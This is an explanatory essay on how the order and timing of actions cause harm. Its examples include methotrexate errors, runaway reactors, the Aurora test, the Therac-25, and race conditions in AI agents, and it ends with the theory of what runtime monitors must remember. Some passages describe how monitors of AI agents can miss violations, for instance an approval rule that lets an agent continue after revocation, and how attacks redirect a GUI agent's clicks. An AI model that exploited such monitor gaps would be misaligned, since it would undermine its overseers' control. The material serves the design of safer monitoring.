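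Taking methotrexate daily instead of weekly has killed people in several countries. *Acute methotrexate toxicity in a patient with psoriasis* cites a study of four Danish registers that identified 173 methotrexate errors. Nearly two-thirds of them caused harm, and nine patients died. Daily use accounted for 31% of the cases and other dosing errors for 62%, so daily use may not explain all nine deaths. In a randomised trial of an antidote, *Comparison of two doses of leucovorin in severe low-dose methotrexate toxicity*, most of the patients had taken methotrexate daily by mistake. Many patients died on either dose of the antidote, partly because many were already severely ill when they joined.

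According to *Trends and variation in unsafe prescribing of methotrexate*, the English health service held an inquiry in 2000 after a patient died from taking methotrexate daily, and the inquiry made 28 recommendations. England's patient safety agency issued a national alert in 2006, and the European Medicines Agency later issued guidance because the errors continued. English prescribers should normally stick to one tablet strength, usually 2.5 mg. This makes it harder to take the wrong amount, but it doesn't prevent patients from taking the tablets on the wrong days.

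### Accumulation: feeding a reactor too fast

To control a reaction that gives off a lot of heat, chemists often put one reagent in the vessel and add the other slowly. If the second reagent reacts as soon as it arrives, the feed rate determines how fast the reaction produces heat, and an operator can stop the reaction by closing the feed valve. Steensma and Westerterp (1988), in *Thermally Safe Operation of a Cooled Semi-Batch Reactor*, state that the main condition for safety is that unreacted material must not build up in large amounts. If it does, closing the valve no longer stops the reaction.

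The danger shows when the cooling fails. A large reactor has little surface for its volume, so without cooling it holds its heat almost as well as a vacuum flask. Whatever reagent is still unreacted then reacts, and nearly all the heat stays in the mixture. A safety lecture from Masaryk University (2020) gives the resulting peak temperature:

peak temperature = process temperature + unreacted share × adiabatic rise

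The adiabatic rise is how much the mixture would heat up if the whole charge reacted with no heat escaping. In a process at 60 °C with an adiabatic rise of 150 K, if the cooling fails when 10% of the reagent is unreacted, the mixture peaks at 60 + 0.1 × 150 = 75 °C. With 80% unreacted, it peaks at 60 + 0.8 × 150 = 180 °C.

Feed rate alone can make that difference. Suppose the recipe calls for 100 kg of reagent, which at 60 °C reacts at a rate of 10% of the amount present per minute. If the operator feeds 1 kg a minute, the unreacted amount levels off at 10 kg, where the reagent reacts as fast as it arrives. If the operator feeds 20 kg a minute, all 100 kg are in the vessel after five minutes, and about 79 kg is still unreacted. The reagent, its total amount and the order of the steps are the same, but a cooling failure at the end of the feed would take the mixture to about 178 °C with the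 fast feed, compared with 75 °C with the slow one.

This example assumes that, until the cooling system fails, it can hold the vessel at 60 °C. With the fast feed, nearly 8 kg react per minute at the end, almost eight times as much as with the slow feed. A cooling system that handles the slow feed well might not keep up with the fast one, even while it is working.

Whether 180 °C is dangerous depends on the mixture. Industria Química, a Spanish trade magazine, notes that the intended reaction often raises the temperature only moderately, which would cause little more than a scare. The danger is greater when the peak is high enough to start a second reaction, such as the breakdown of the product. If this mixture decomposed at 150 °C, the slow feed would leave a margin of 75 degrees and the fast feed would leave none. *Synthesis of 4-chloro-3-nitrobenzotrifluoride* describes a scheme by the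 chemist Francis Stoessel that engineers commonly use to sort processes into five classes by comparing temperatures such as the process temperature, the peak temperature and the boiling point.

Reagent can also build up when the operator feeds it at the correct rate but the reaction slows down. *Excess Cooling Can Cause a Runaway Reaction*, a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes an accident in which a batch became too cold. About 30% of one reagent is thought to have built up unreacted, and the reaction later ran away. Studies and simulations suggested that this amount might not have been enough to cause the runaway by itself, and that another source of heat, such as a steam leak, may have contributed. At Griesheim, reagent built up because the stirrer was not running.

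So a limit on the feed rate is safe only while the reagent reacts as fast as it is added. The danger depends more directly on the amount of unreacted reagent in the vessel, which ordinary gauges don't measure. Some plants estimate this amount continuously from the conditions in the vessel and keep it below a limit. A simpler precaution is an interlock that closes the feed valve if the cooling fails, the stirrer stops or the temperature falls too low. The interlock can't remove reagent already in the vessel, so the feed has to be slow beforehand.

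### Phase: the Aurora test

The voltage on an electricity grid rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second, and so does the voltage from a generator. The two must rise and fall together before an operator connects them by closing a circuit breaker (a heavy-duty switch). If the operator closes the breaker when they are out of step, the grid wrenches the generator's heavy rotor into line almost instantly, which can damage the generator, the shaft and the transformer.

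In March 2007, engineers at the US Department of Energy's laboratory in Idaho deliberately reconnected a 3.8 MVA diesel generator to the grid out of step, in an experiment known as the Aurora test. According to EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, they opened and closed the breaker between the generator and the grid several times, until the repeated stress damaged the machine. Opening and closing a breaker is routine, and the same operations in the same order would have done no harm if the generator had been in step with the grid each time the breaker closed.

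The test was a simulated attack, and accounts differ on whether the breaker's synchronism check was working. A synchronism check is a relay that lets the breaker close only if the voltages on its two sides are nearly equal, at the same frequency and in phase (TestGuy, *Sync Check Relay (25) Fundamentals and Testing Explained*). *Aurora Vulnerability Mitigation Techniques using UR Technology* (GE Digital Energy, 2015) reports that the breaker operated without one, on the assumption that attackers had already disabled it. Others maintain that the check was active. If GE Digital Energy is right, the test showed what an attacker could do after defeating the check, and utilities should concentrate on protecting it. If the check was active, it is not sufficient, and generators need further protection.

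A delay before the breaker may close again is one such protection. Generators have their own relays that disconnect them in abnormal conditions, but engineers make these relays tolerate brief disturbances so that generators stay connected through them. If the breaker has to stay open for longer than that tolerance, the relays have time to disconnect the generator before the breaker closes. However, customers may wait longer for power after a harmless fault.

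The delay does not bring the voltages back into step. If two car indicators start together, one flashing 60 times a minute and the other 61, they are exactly opposite after 30 seconds and flash together again after a minute. Waiting 30 seconds is therefore worse than waiting one second or 60. A generator disconnected from the grid drifts in and out of step with it in the same way. No waiting time guarantees a safe closing, so a person or device has to compare the two voltages first.

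That comparison can be wrong. Nagpal, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *A Tale of Two Out-of-Phase Synchronizing Events at BC Hydro*, investigated an accident in which a Canadian utility connected a generator 180 degrees out of phase, the greatest possible mismatch. The staff didn't notice at the time. A wiring error had inverted the reference voltage used by the automatic synchroniser, the dial that operators watch and the synchronism check, so all three gave matching but wrong results. The breaker had a separate protection against out-of-phase closing, but nobody had enabled it.

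A correct comparison can also go out of date before the breaker closes. A breaker takes a moment to move, so the command has to come slightly early. Gross, Anderson and Young (1997), in *Avoid Generator and System Damage Due to a Slow Synchronizing Breaker*, explain that if the breaker moves more slowly than expected, the two sides can drift out of phase before the contacts meet. A report by IEEE PSRC, a committee of power engineers, notes an increasing number of out-of-phase connections that have damaged generators and transformers.

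### Minimum gap, maximum gap and rate limit

These precautions call for different rules, though people often describe them all as "not too fast" or "not too slow". A minimum gap sets the shortest time allowed between one event and the next, and a maximum gap sets the longest. A rate limit caps the number of events, or the amount of material, in any window of a given length, where a window is the stretch of past time that the rule takes into account.

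Suppose a radiotherapy clinic requires fractions to be at least six hours and at most three days apart, with no more than six in any seven days. The six-hour minimum comes from the Royal College, and O'Shea and colleagues planned with a limit of six fractions a week. The three-day maximum is invented for this example and is just long enough to allow a normal weekend.

| Schedule | Minimum gap | Maximum gap | Rate limit |
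|---|---|---|---|
| one fraction every weekday | kept | kept | kept |
| the same, plus a second fraction three hours after Monday's | broken | kept | kept |
| two fractions every weekday, eight hours apart | kept | kept | broken |
| one fraction every weekday, with one whole week missed | kept | broken | kept |

Each rule catches a schedule that the other two allow, so the clinic needs all three.

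A minimum gap is the strictest kind of rate limit, one that allows a single event per window. Looser rate limits with the same average allow events to fall closer together. If a pharmacy supplies a methotrexate patient with four weekly doses every 28 days, the average is right, but the patient can take all four in the first four days. Only a rule of one dose in any seven days prevents that. A strict minimum gap would make little sense for a reactor, because reagent flows in continuously and the danger depends on how much accumulates. The rule that Kekatos and colleagues ran in MonPoly was also a rate limit. It allowed no more than two operations in six hours, so it would have permitted two operations one second apart.

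The rules also differ in how they are broken. People break a minimum gap or a rate limit by acting, for example by giving the second fraction too early or opening the feed valve too far, and an interlock can block that action. A maximum gap is broken when nobody acts in time, so there is no action to block. In Ireland, the hospitals needed a way to deliver the missing treatments. A clock can warn staff that a deadline is near, but they still have to be able to give the treatment.

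Sometimes no schedule can satisfy every rule. If a patient misses the last week of a seven-week course of radiotherapy, all the remaining fractions fall after the planned finishing date. The draft guidance compares the options for a course of 70 Gy. Giving the last five fractions over an extra working week lengthens the course by seven days and lowers the tumour's effective dose by about 9%. Starting on the Saturday and giving two fractions on each of two days cuts the extension to three days and the loss to 4%. Larger fractions can make up the whole loss, but with a five-day extension they raise the effective dose to healthy tissue by 6.7%. The doctor and patient then have to decide how much extra damage to accept for a better chance of controlling the tumour.

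## Mixed steps: when two actors each do the right thing

Harm can also come from how two actors' steps mix, even when neither actor makes a mistake. An interleaving is one possible ordering of the combined steps of two or more actors that keeps each actor's own steps in sequence. A race condition is a fault that appears in only some interleavings.

### Two withdrawals from one account

Suppose a couple share an account that holds 100, and each asks a different cash machine for 80 at about the same time. Each machine first checks that the balance covers the request and then, if it does, pays out the money and deducts it.

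| Order | Balance at each check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| check 1, pay 1, check 2, pay 2 | 100, then 20 | machine 2 refuses, 20 left |
| check 2, pay 2, check 1, pay 1 | 100, then 20 | machine 1 refuses, 20 left |
| check 1, check 2, pay 1, pay 2 | 100 both times | overdrawn by 60 |
| check 1, check 2, pay 2, pay 1 | 100 both times | overdrawn by 60 |
| check 2, check 1, pay 1, pay 2 | 100 both times | overdrawn by 60 |
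| check 2, check 1, pay 2, pay 1 | 100 both times | overdrawn by 60 |

The account is safe only if one machine finishes before the other starts. Both machines run their checks in all six orders, so a monitor that read each machine's log separately would find nothing wrong.

The result is worse if each machine takes three steps: read the balance, pay out, and write a new balance calculated from the figure it read. Two machines that both read 100 will both write 20. The couple then have 160 in cash, and the bank's books still show 20 in the account. Only two of the 20 possible orders of these steps are safe.

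### Why testing misses races

If one actor has m steps and the other has n, the number of interleavings is

(m + n)! / (m! n!)

because choosing which of the m + n places go to the first actor settles the whole order. Two steps each give 6 interleavings, three give 20, and ten give 184,756. A team that tried a thousand different orders of the ten-step version would cover about half of one percent of them.

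Testers also miss races because they rarely get to pick the order of the steps. Four of the six orders in the table reveal the bank's fault, so anyone who picked orders at random would find it almost at once. In practice, the order depends on when each machine happens to act, and that strongly favours the safe orders. If a hundredth of a second passes between check and payment, and the two withdrawals start at random moments in the same minute, they overlap about once in 3,000 tries. A tester working alone at one machine will never see an overlap. Even after a failure, repeating the same steps usually produces a different interleaving, so the fault seems to have gone away.

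### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by the Canadian company AECL. Lecture slides by Feitelson list six known accidents between 1985 and 1987 in which it gave patients massive overdoses. The two best understood happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, and Leveson and Turner reconstructed them in detail in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

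The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times greater, because a filter in the beam's path absorbed most of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. A beam at X-ray strength with the turntable set for electrons would give a huge overdose. Such machines traditionally had electromechanical interlocks to prevent this, but Leveson and Turner note that AECL had replaced many of them with software checks.

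On 21 March 1986, the operator at Tyler typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, and pressed return until she was back at the bottom of the screen, which then displayed "beam ready". But the software had already read the first entry, chosen beam settings for X-rays, and started to set the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds. The programmers meant it to check for edits during this time, but because of a bug it stopped checking after the first of several short waits and missed her correction. Another part of the program, running at the same time, read the corrected entry and turned the turntable to the electron position.

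When she switched on the beam, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the one she had requested. The machine often paused for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed, and it fired again. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. The patient died five months after the treatment. On 11 April, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

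The centre had treated more than 500 patients on the machine over two years before the first of these accidents. By then the operator had become fast enough with practice to finish a correction within the eight seconds. AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine after the first accident and could not reproduce the fault. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator and found that the fault depended on typing speed. He had to practise before he could type fast enough to reproduce it himself. AECL again could not reproduce it until he explained that the typing had to be fast.

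Unusual editing, as well as speed, could trigger the fault. An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same error, and at the University of Chicago its fuses blew whenever a new class of students started using it. The physicist there traced this to the way the students edited. Nobody received an overdose, because separate hardware circuits kept the beam off.

AECL first told hospitals to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape over its contacts. It later changed the software to check for edits until all the magnets were set. It also added a circuit that, according to Leveson and Turner, halts the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation. The circuit is probably the better protection, because it works even if nobody has found the dangerous interleaving.

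### The gap between checking and acting

In both examples, an actor checks something and then acts later as if it were still true. Security engineers call the gap between the check and the action "time of check to time of use". It can be very short in ordinary software, but an AI agent usually has to work out its next move between looking and acting. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured the gap for an agent that operates a desktop computer by taking screenshots and clicking. Over ten tasks, the gap between screenshot and click averaged 6.51 seconds. With a gap that long, the two random withdrawals would overlap about one time in five instead of once in 3,000.

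Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, were the first to study this problem in agents that call software tools. They took 66 tasks from AgentDojo and judged by hand that 56 were open to it, because an early call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumes it hasn't changed. They then tried three defences with GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage such plans cut the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
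- An automatic monitor that looked for risky pairs of calls caught 14% of the vulnerable plans the agent produced.
- Fusing two calls into one tool cut the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three together, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66. A monitor that catches 14% of 55 plans would flag about eight, which is 12% of 66, so the 12% may count only the plans the monitor caught. Nobody changed the calendar in the meantime, so the study measured opportunities for harm, not harm itself.

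In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made conditions change while ten open-source browser agents worked on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites. In one example, the user had set a limit of $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had checked it. Three agents resisted pop-ups and shifting layouts because they selected buttons by their identity in the page's code rather than their position on the screen. But all ten failed every case in which a price changed or a one-time password expired.

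Jiang and colleagues tested a defence that records changes to the page while the agent is choosing an action, and cancels that action if it finds any. With one agent and ten runs of each case, it cut the share of cases that went wrong at least once from 100% to zero. Telling the agent to be careful about page updates made no difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step. Its main drawback is probably needless interruptions, because many pages change constantly as advertisements refresh. Cancelling a late password entry still leaves the user logged out.

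Xu tested a similar recheck against deliberate attacks, in which another program on the same computer changed what lay under the agent's click. Without the recheck, one of these attacks redirected all 45 of Claude Opus 4.6's clicks. Comparing the screen again just before the click stopped that attack, and another that covered part or all of the screen, in all 180 trials. It stopped almost none of the attacks that changed a web page's behaviour without changing its appearance, because it compares only what is visible on the screen. Xu saw no false alarms in 30 harmless trials, but so few trials can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 10%.

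Software companies have also had to fix such gaps in released products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories for three agent products in which an approval did not cover what the agent then did. In five of them something had changed after the approval, as when someone approved a script and its contents were different by the time it ran. (The other 12 were mismatches from the start, with no race involved.)

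### Locks, indivisible operations and rechecks

With a lock, the first cash machine reserves the account and the second waits until the first has finished, so only the two safe orders remain. The drawbacks are waiting and sometimes deadlock, where two actors each hold something the other needs and neither can continue.

An alternative is to let both actors work freely and check at the end whether anything they relied on has changed. If it has, one of them starts again. Database engineers call this optimistic concurrency control. It works well when conflicts are rare and starting again takes little work.

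Both methods suit databases, where a transaction takes milliseconds. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how the two methods perform when the actors are AI agents that take seconds or minutes. In one case, an agent replaced a faulty version of some software on several services while another agent made a trial copy of one of those services. The first agent had listed the services before the copy existed, and the second had read the faulty version before the repair. Both reported success, but the copy still had the faulty version. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have had the correct version.

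They ran ten such pairs of tasks ten times with each method.

| Method | Speed compared with taking turns | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| no coordination | about 1.5 times | only 13% of runs ended correctly |
| locks | 1.04 times | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| start again after a conflict | 0.93 times | 0.95 restarts per run, 1.83 times the token cost |
| notify the affected agent | 1.4 times | about 5% of runs ended wrongly |

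In the last method, which is Lyu and colleagues' own, the system tells an agent when something it has read changes, and the agent decides which of its steps to redo. This saves most of the lost time, but correctness then depends on a language model's judgement. Lyu and colleagues built every pair of tasks to conflict, so the 13% doesn't indicate how often uncoordinated agents go wrong in ordinary use.

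An indivisible operation combines the check and the action in one step that nothing can interrupt, such as "deduct 80 if the balance is at least 80". Two machines with one step each can run in only two orders, and both are safe. A version number can serve the same purpose. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent with two sessions, in which an approved but delayed write replaced a newer version of a file. In a controlled test, the system blocked all 160 conflicting writes when it checked the file's version number at the moment of writing.

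A version number also shows when someone has made a change and then reversed it. If a third person takes out 80 and puts it back between the check and the payment, the balance is 100 again but the version number has changed. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) compares two checks on industrial equipment that differ only in whether they detect such reversed changes.

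Indivisible operations are harder to arrange when the approval and the thing to be changed belong to different services. Santos-Grueiro's solution is an expiring, single-use permit. The approval service issues it for one exact change, and the other service uses it up in the same indivisible step as the change. The whole process, from checking the approval to making the change, typically took about 50 milliseconds. However, the permit stays valid until it expires, even if the owner withdraws the approval. A short expiry limits that risk but can stop legitimate work. On a busy desktop computer, almost no requests finished in time when permits expired after a tenth of a second, and all of them did when permits lasted ten seconds, provided they weren't competing for the same record.

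Rechecking just before acting is the easiest remedy to add, but it leaves a gap between the check and the action. "Recheck, then pay" is still two steps, so two machines can still interleave them in six ways, four of them harmful. Rechecking only makes the harmful orders less likely. In Jiang and colleagues' system, the gap fell from about 10 seconds to 0.13, which would cut the chance that the two random withdrawals overlap from about 31% to 0.4%. In Santos-Grueiro's comparison, a recheck stopped every write whose approval the owner had withdrawn before the recheck but none whose approval was withdrawn just after, while the permit stopped both kinds.

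### Logs from several machines

A monitor that looks for races needs to know the order of events on different machines, and sometimes the logs do not contain it. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined what they do contain. One event "happened before" another in three cases:

1. Both events are on the same machine, and the first came earlier there.
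2. The first is the sending of a message, and the second is its receipt.
3. A chain of such steps leads from the first event to the second.

If neither event happened before the other by this definition, their order is undetermined. The relation is therefore a partial order, meaning it ranks some pairs of events but not others.

Suppose an owner uses machine A to revoke permission to delete files, and A then sends a notice to machine B. B deletes folder 1, receives the notice, and then deletes folder 2. Machine C deletes folder 3 and exchanges no messages. The rule is that nobody may delete anything after the revocation.

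| Deletion | Relation to the revocation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| folder 1, on B before the notice arrived | undetermined | unknown |
| folder 2, on B after the notice arrived | after it | broke the rule |
| folder 3, on C | undetermined | unknown |

The deletion of folder 2 came after the revocation because a chain of events connects them: the revocation, the sending of the notice, its receipt, and then the deletion. No chain connects the revocation with the other two deletions. The six events could interleave in 60 ways without the message, but only 18 with it. In some of those 18, folder 1 is deleted before the revocation, and in others after. This record can prove that a deletion broke the rule but cannot prove that one kept it, since that would require a message to A, sent after the deletion and received before the revocation.

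Timestamps show which of two events came first only if they differ by more than the clocks' combined error. If each clock is within 50 milliseconds of the true time, two events stamped 120 milliseconds apart must have happened in that order, but two stamped 80 milliseconds apart could have happened in either order. Lamport's article also describes counters that put all events into a single order, which helps machines agree on whose turn it is. But the counters order undetermined pairs by convention, so the resulting order is not evidence of what happened first.

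A monitor that reads these logs risks either a false alarm or a missed violation for folders 1 and 3. More careful analysis won't help, because the logs never recorded the order of the deletions and revocations. The designer can avoid the problem by sending every deletion through machine A, so that A's log records deletions and revocations in a single order. But then every deletion has to wait for A, and none can happen while A is down.

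## How much of the past a monitor must remember

Even when a log records the full order of events, a monitor may need very little of it. The interlock on the two-valve reactor blocked five unsafe orders by checking the valves' present positions, with no log at all. This suggests an objection to the whole idea that order can be the danger:

1. What can happen next depends only on the present state.
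2. A monitor can observe the present state.
3. A monitor therefore needs no history, and the danger always lies in a state, never in an order.

Some monitors for AI agents seem to fit this description. The monitor in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) pauses each tool call, works out the state the call would produce, and blocks the call if that state violates the policy, which takes only that state into account.

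### Is the present state enough?

Some rules are about how a situation came about, so a monitor can't always check them from the present state, even though what can happen next depends, by definition, only on that state. *VIGIL* (2026), a system that holds AI agents to written procedures, includes a rule that certain files must pass validation before any later step uses them. Validating a file need not change it, so a validated file and an unvalidated one can be identical. Later steps would run the same way on both, but only using the validated one satisfies the rule.

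*Agents as Software* (2026) takes a similar position on actions with serious consequences. The trace must show that the agent made the required checks in order, even if the facts those checks would establish already hold. In one example, the monitor blocks a refund because the agent has not verified the return receipt. It does so even if the customer has sent the goods back and the refund would do no harm, because without the check the shop would be relying on luck for that outcome.

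The assumption that a monitor can observe the state is even harder to defend. Kalman's *Lectures on Controllability and Observability* (1968) points out that in general nobody can observe a system's states directly, only its outputs. Many different states can produce the same output. A thermometer in a reactor held at 60 °C gives the same reading with 10 kg of unreacted reagent in the vessel as with 79 kg. A monitor can distinguish the two using a record of how fast the operator fed the reagent.

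Many platforms decide what a piece of code may do by inspecting the call stack, which lists the procedures that are currently running. *Access Control based on Execution History* (Abadi and Fournet, 2003) points out that this ignores the effects of procedures that have finished. Suppose a trusted program calls an untrusted procedure, waits for it to finish, and then deletes a file. The untrusted procedure is no longer on the stack, but it may have changed which file the program is about to delete. Abadi and Fournet propose storing the program's current rights in a variable, instead of keeping a full list of the code that has run. Each time a piece of code runs, the system removes from the variable any right that code does not have. The program in the example would lose the right to delete files, and would have to restore it explicitly.

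With AI agents, the hidden part of the state is often what the agent has read. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the company, a possible leak like the one in *SafetyDrift*. Just before the email goes out, the database and the mail server look the same whether or not the agent has read any data. The agent's working memory contains the text it read, at least until the software compresses it, but a monitor that searched that memory would be consulting the history.

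A defender of the objection can answer each of these cases by adding something to the state, such as a mark on every validated file or a flag that is set when the agent reads confidential data. With enough additions, a monitor can decide from the present state alone. But something has to set the flag when the agent reads the data, and from then on the flag is a memory of that event. *State* (Rosenberg, 2006) defines state as the part of a system's history that the system needs in order to behave correctly in the future.

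A monitor can discard most of the trace, as the objection says, but order can still be the danger because it often determines which state the system reaches. For example, the owner's permission is in force after "revoke, approve" but not after "approve, revoke".

### Equivalent histories

Two histories are equivalent if every continuation, meaning any further sequence of events, is safe after one exactly when it is safe after the other. A monitor can forget which of two equivalent histories occurred and still judge correctly whether later events are safe.

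Suppose an owner can approve and revoke as often as she likes, and an agent may delete files whenever her latest instruction is an approval. The histories "approve" and "revoke, approve" are equivalent because the same later actions are safe after both. "Approve" and "approve, revoke" are not equivalent, because "delete" is safe only after the first. Every history falls into one of two classes, depending on whether the latest instruction is an approval, so the monitor needs only a single yes-or-no flag. If the owner hasn't given any instruction, the flag is "no".

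The counts below leave out one class, the histories that already contain a forbidden deletion, because a monitor that blocks such deletions never encounters them.

To apply the rule without error, a monitor needs at least as many different memory states as there are classes, and that many is enough. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved this around 1958 for machines that read strings of symbols.

If the monitor has fewer possible memory contents than there are classes of histories, at least two histories from different classes must leave it with the same contents. Some continuation is safe after one and harmful after the other, but the monitor will respond identically in both cases, so it must either stop something harmless or let something harmful through. Poremba and Bun (2026) explain this half of the argument for students in *Limitations of Finite Automata*.

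*The Myhill-Nerode Theorem and Implications* (Malkin, 2024) shows that one memory state per class is also enough. The monitor stores only the name of the current class, and when an event arrives it switches to the class of the lengthened history. The current class and the event determine the next class, because equivalent histories stay equivalent when the same event is added to both. If some later sequence distinguished the lengthened histories, then the event followed by that sequence would have distinguished the original ones.

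The theorem is about monitors that never make mistakes. A monitor with less memory has to merge some classes of histories, but it may still be useful if the histories it confuses are rare. A looser version of the idea applies to monitors that estimate risks. *Computational Mechanics* treats two histories as equivalent if they give the same probabilities for everything that might follow.

### Five levels of memory

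Rules differ in the kind of information a monitor must remember to check them. For each rule in the table, the memory listed in the row above is not enough.

| What the monitor keeps | A rule it can enforce | Histories it would confuse with less memory |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | never delete the payroll folder | none |
| the set of past events | delete only after an approval | no events; "approve" |
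| how often each event has occurred | each approval covers one deletion | "approve, delete"; "approve, approve, delete" |
| the full order of events | delete only if the latest instruction is an approval | "approve, revoke"; "revoke, approve" |
| the order and the times | delete only within 24 hours of the latest approval | "approve" an hour ago; "approve" two days ago |

The rule that each approval covers one deletion divides histories into infinitely many classes, because the number of unused approvals has no upper limit. For example, three deletions are safe after three unused approvals but not after two. Malkin gives the same argument for strings with equal numbers of zeros and ones. In practice this hardly matters, since a 20-bit counter can count to a million.

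The levels rank the kind of information a monitor keeps, not the amount, so even a rule near the bottom of the table may need very little memory. The rule about the latest instruction takes one flag. *Comparison of the Expressive Power of Language-Based Access Control Models* (Takata and Seki, 2009) gives another example, in which a program may call one procedure only after it has called another an odd number of times. A monitor can enforce this rule with one flag that flips at each call to the second procedure. A monitor that keeps only the set of past events can't enforce it, because the set doesn't record further calls to that procedure after the first. The set can also take much more memory than a flag, since with 30 types of event it has more than a billion possible values.

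Some kinds of memory don't fit on the ladder. A call stack is enough to enforce "no deletions while a backup is running", but not "no deletions once any backup has run", because a finished backup leaves the stack. The set of past events is enough to enforce the second rule but not the first, because after one complete backup it already contains a start and a finish, so it doesn't change when the next backup starts. Fong proved in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (2004) that neither kind of memory can replace the other. He arranged all the possible kinds in a lattice, a partial ranking with no memory at the bottom and the full history at the top.

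### The Chinese Wall

A monitor can enforce a well-known rule from finance by remembering only the set of past actions, without their order. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) describes an analyst whose firm advises many companies. The analyst may not advise a company while holding inside knowledge of its competitor. The firm therefore groups its clients by industry and lets each analyst see the files of at most one company in each industry. Analysts can choose any company at first, but after each choice they can't see the files of that company's competitors.

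Suppose the firm has files on Oil Company A, Oil Company B and Bank A. A new analyst may open any of them. Once she opens one oil company's files, she may still open the bank's, but the monitor must refuse any later request for the other oil company's.

An analyst may not read both oil companies' files in either order, so the danger doesn't depend on the order, which only determines which request the monitor refuses. The monitor must still remember what each analyst has read, because a request for Oil Company B's files is acceptable only from an analyst who hasn't read Oil Company A's. It needs to distinguish three kinds of history: the analyst has read neither oil company's files, has read Oil Company A's, or has read Oil Company B's. Reading the bank's files makes no difference while the firm has no other bank as a client.

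Brewer and Nash store this memory as a grid with a row for each person and a column for each file, where each cell records whether that person has opened that file. They compare the grid with the Bell-LaPadula model, a military scheme that gives people and files fixed security labels. A firm could imitate the Chinese Wall with labels by clearing each analyst in advance for one company per industry. But if a colleague falls ill and a manager wants to switch an analyst's clearance to a competing company, the switch is safe only if the analyst has never opened the original company's files. The labels can't show whether she has, because they record only what she is allowed to read.

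A record of who opened which file still doesn't prevent every leak. If one analyst copies Oil Company A's secrets into the bank's file, a colleague who works for Oil Company B and the bank can read them there, without either analyst opening a forbidden file. Brewer and Nash therefore add a rule that analysts may write to a company's files only if they can't read another company's confidential files. Kaptein and colleagues describe a modern version with two AI agents, one advising on deals and one trading. Confidential information can pass between the agents while each stays within its own permissions, so the researchers propose a record that covers all of a firm's agents.

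### Fong's theorem

Fong asked exactly which rules a monitor can enforce if it keeps only the set of events it has allowed so far. He found that the Chinese Wall is one of them. The monitor lets an analyst open a company's file if the set shows that the analyst has already opened a file from that company, or has opened none from the company's industry.

Several other established rules also need only the set of past events. In one, a program that has read untrustworthy data may no longer write to more trustworthy files. In another, a program that has opened a network connection counts as a browser and may no longer read the user's files. Under rules like these, a single event permanently rules out some later actions, whatever else happened before or after it.

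Fong then proved that the set is not always enough. With four events, a, b, c and d, a policy might allow exactly two complete sequences, abcd and badc, along with their beginnings, such as "ab" and "bad". To enforce this policy, a monitor that keeps only the set would have to allow every step of both sequences.

| Set in memory | Event the monitor must allow next | Sequence that requires it |
|---|---|---|
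| empty | a | abcd |
| {a} | b | abcd |
| {a, b} | c | abcd |
| {a, b, c} | d | abcd |
| empty | b | badc |
| {b} | a | badc |
| {a, b} | d | badc |
| {a, b, d} | c | badc |

Suppose the events arrive in the order a, b, d, c. The monitor allows a when the set is empty and b when it is {a}. With {a, b} in memory it must allow d, and with {a, b, d} it must allow c, because badc requires both. So it allows abdc, which the policy forbids. By the same reasoning it also allows bacd.

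The monitor cannot avoid the contradiction by rejecting d when the set is {a, b}, because it would then block badc, which the policy permits. Starting with some events already in the set does not help either, because they would be there in both cases. Therefore, no such monitor exists.

A monitor that stores only the set of past events can't enforce a policy that allows only c after "ab" and only d after "ba", because both histories produce the same set. The monitor has more than enough memory for this policy, since a set drawn from four events has 16 possible values and the policy has just eight classes of equivalent histories. It fails because it records which events occurred but not their order.

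The same thing happens with approvals. If the rule is only that an approval must come before a deletion, the set is enough, because the monitor just has to check it for "approve". But if the owner can also revoke approval, and both instructions come before the deletion, the set is {approve, revoke} whichever came first. The monitor must then either block the deletion, which stops the legitimate sequence "revoke, approve, delete", or allow it, which lets through "approve, revoke, delete". It therefore gets at best five of the six orders of the three actions right.

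This mistake is easy to make. Kaptein and colleagues propose a rule that blocks a high-risk agent's external actions unless a human approval appears earlier in the run. A monitor can enforce this rule by remembering only which events have occurred, not their order, but the rule as written would also let the agent continue after the owner had withdrawn the approval.

Keeping the full order would solve the problem, but other solutions need less memory. Fong considers monitors that can delete events from the set they store. If each new instruction erases the previous one, "approve, revoke" leaves {revoke} and "revoke, approve" leaves {approve}, so the monitor can tell them apart. This doesn't work for every policy. Two types of event can form eight sequences of length three but only four sets, so some sequences must end in the same set whatever the monitor erases. Fong constructs a policy that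 treats all eight sequences differently, which these monitors can't enforce.

Another solution is to change how the system records events. Fong points out that if every event includes its position in the sequence, the set of events contains the whole order, and a monitor that keeps the set can enforce anything that a monitor with the full history can. However, the set grows with every event. A company could use a milder version by numbering its approvals and including in each revocation the number of the approval it cancels. The monitor would then look for an approval whose number does not appear in any revocation.

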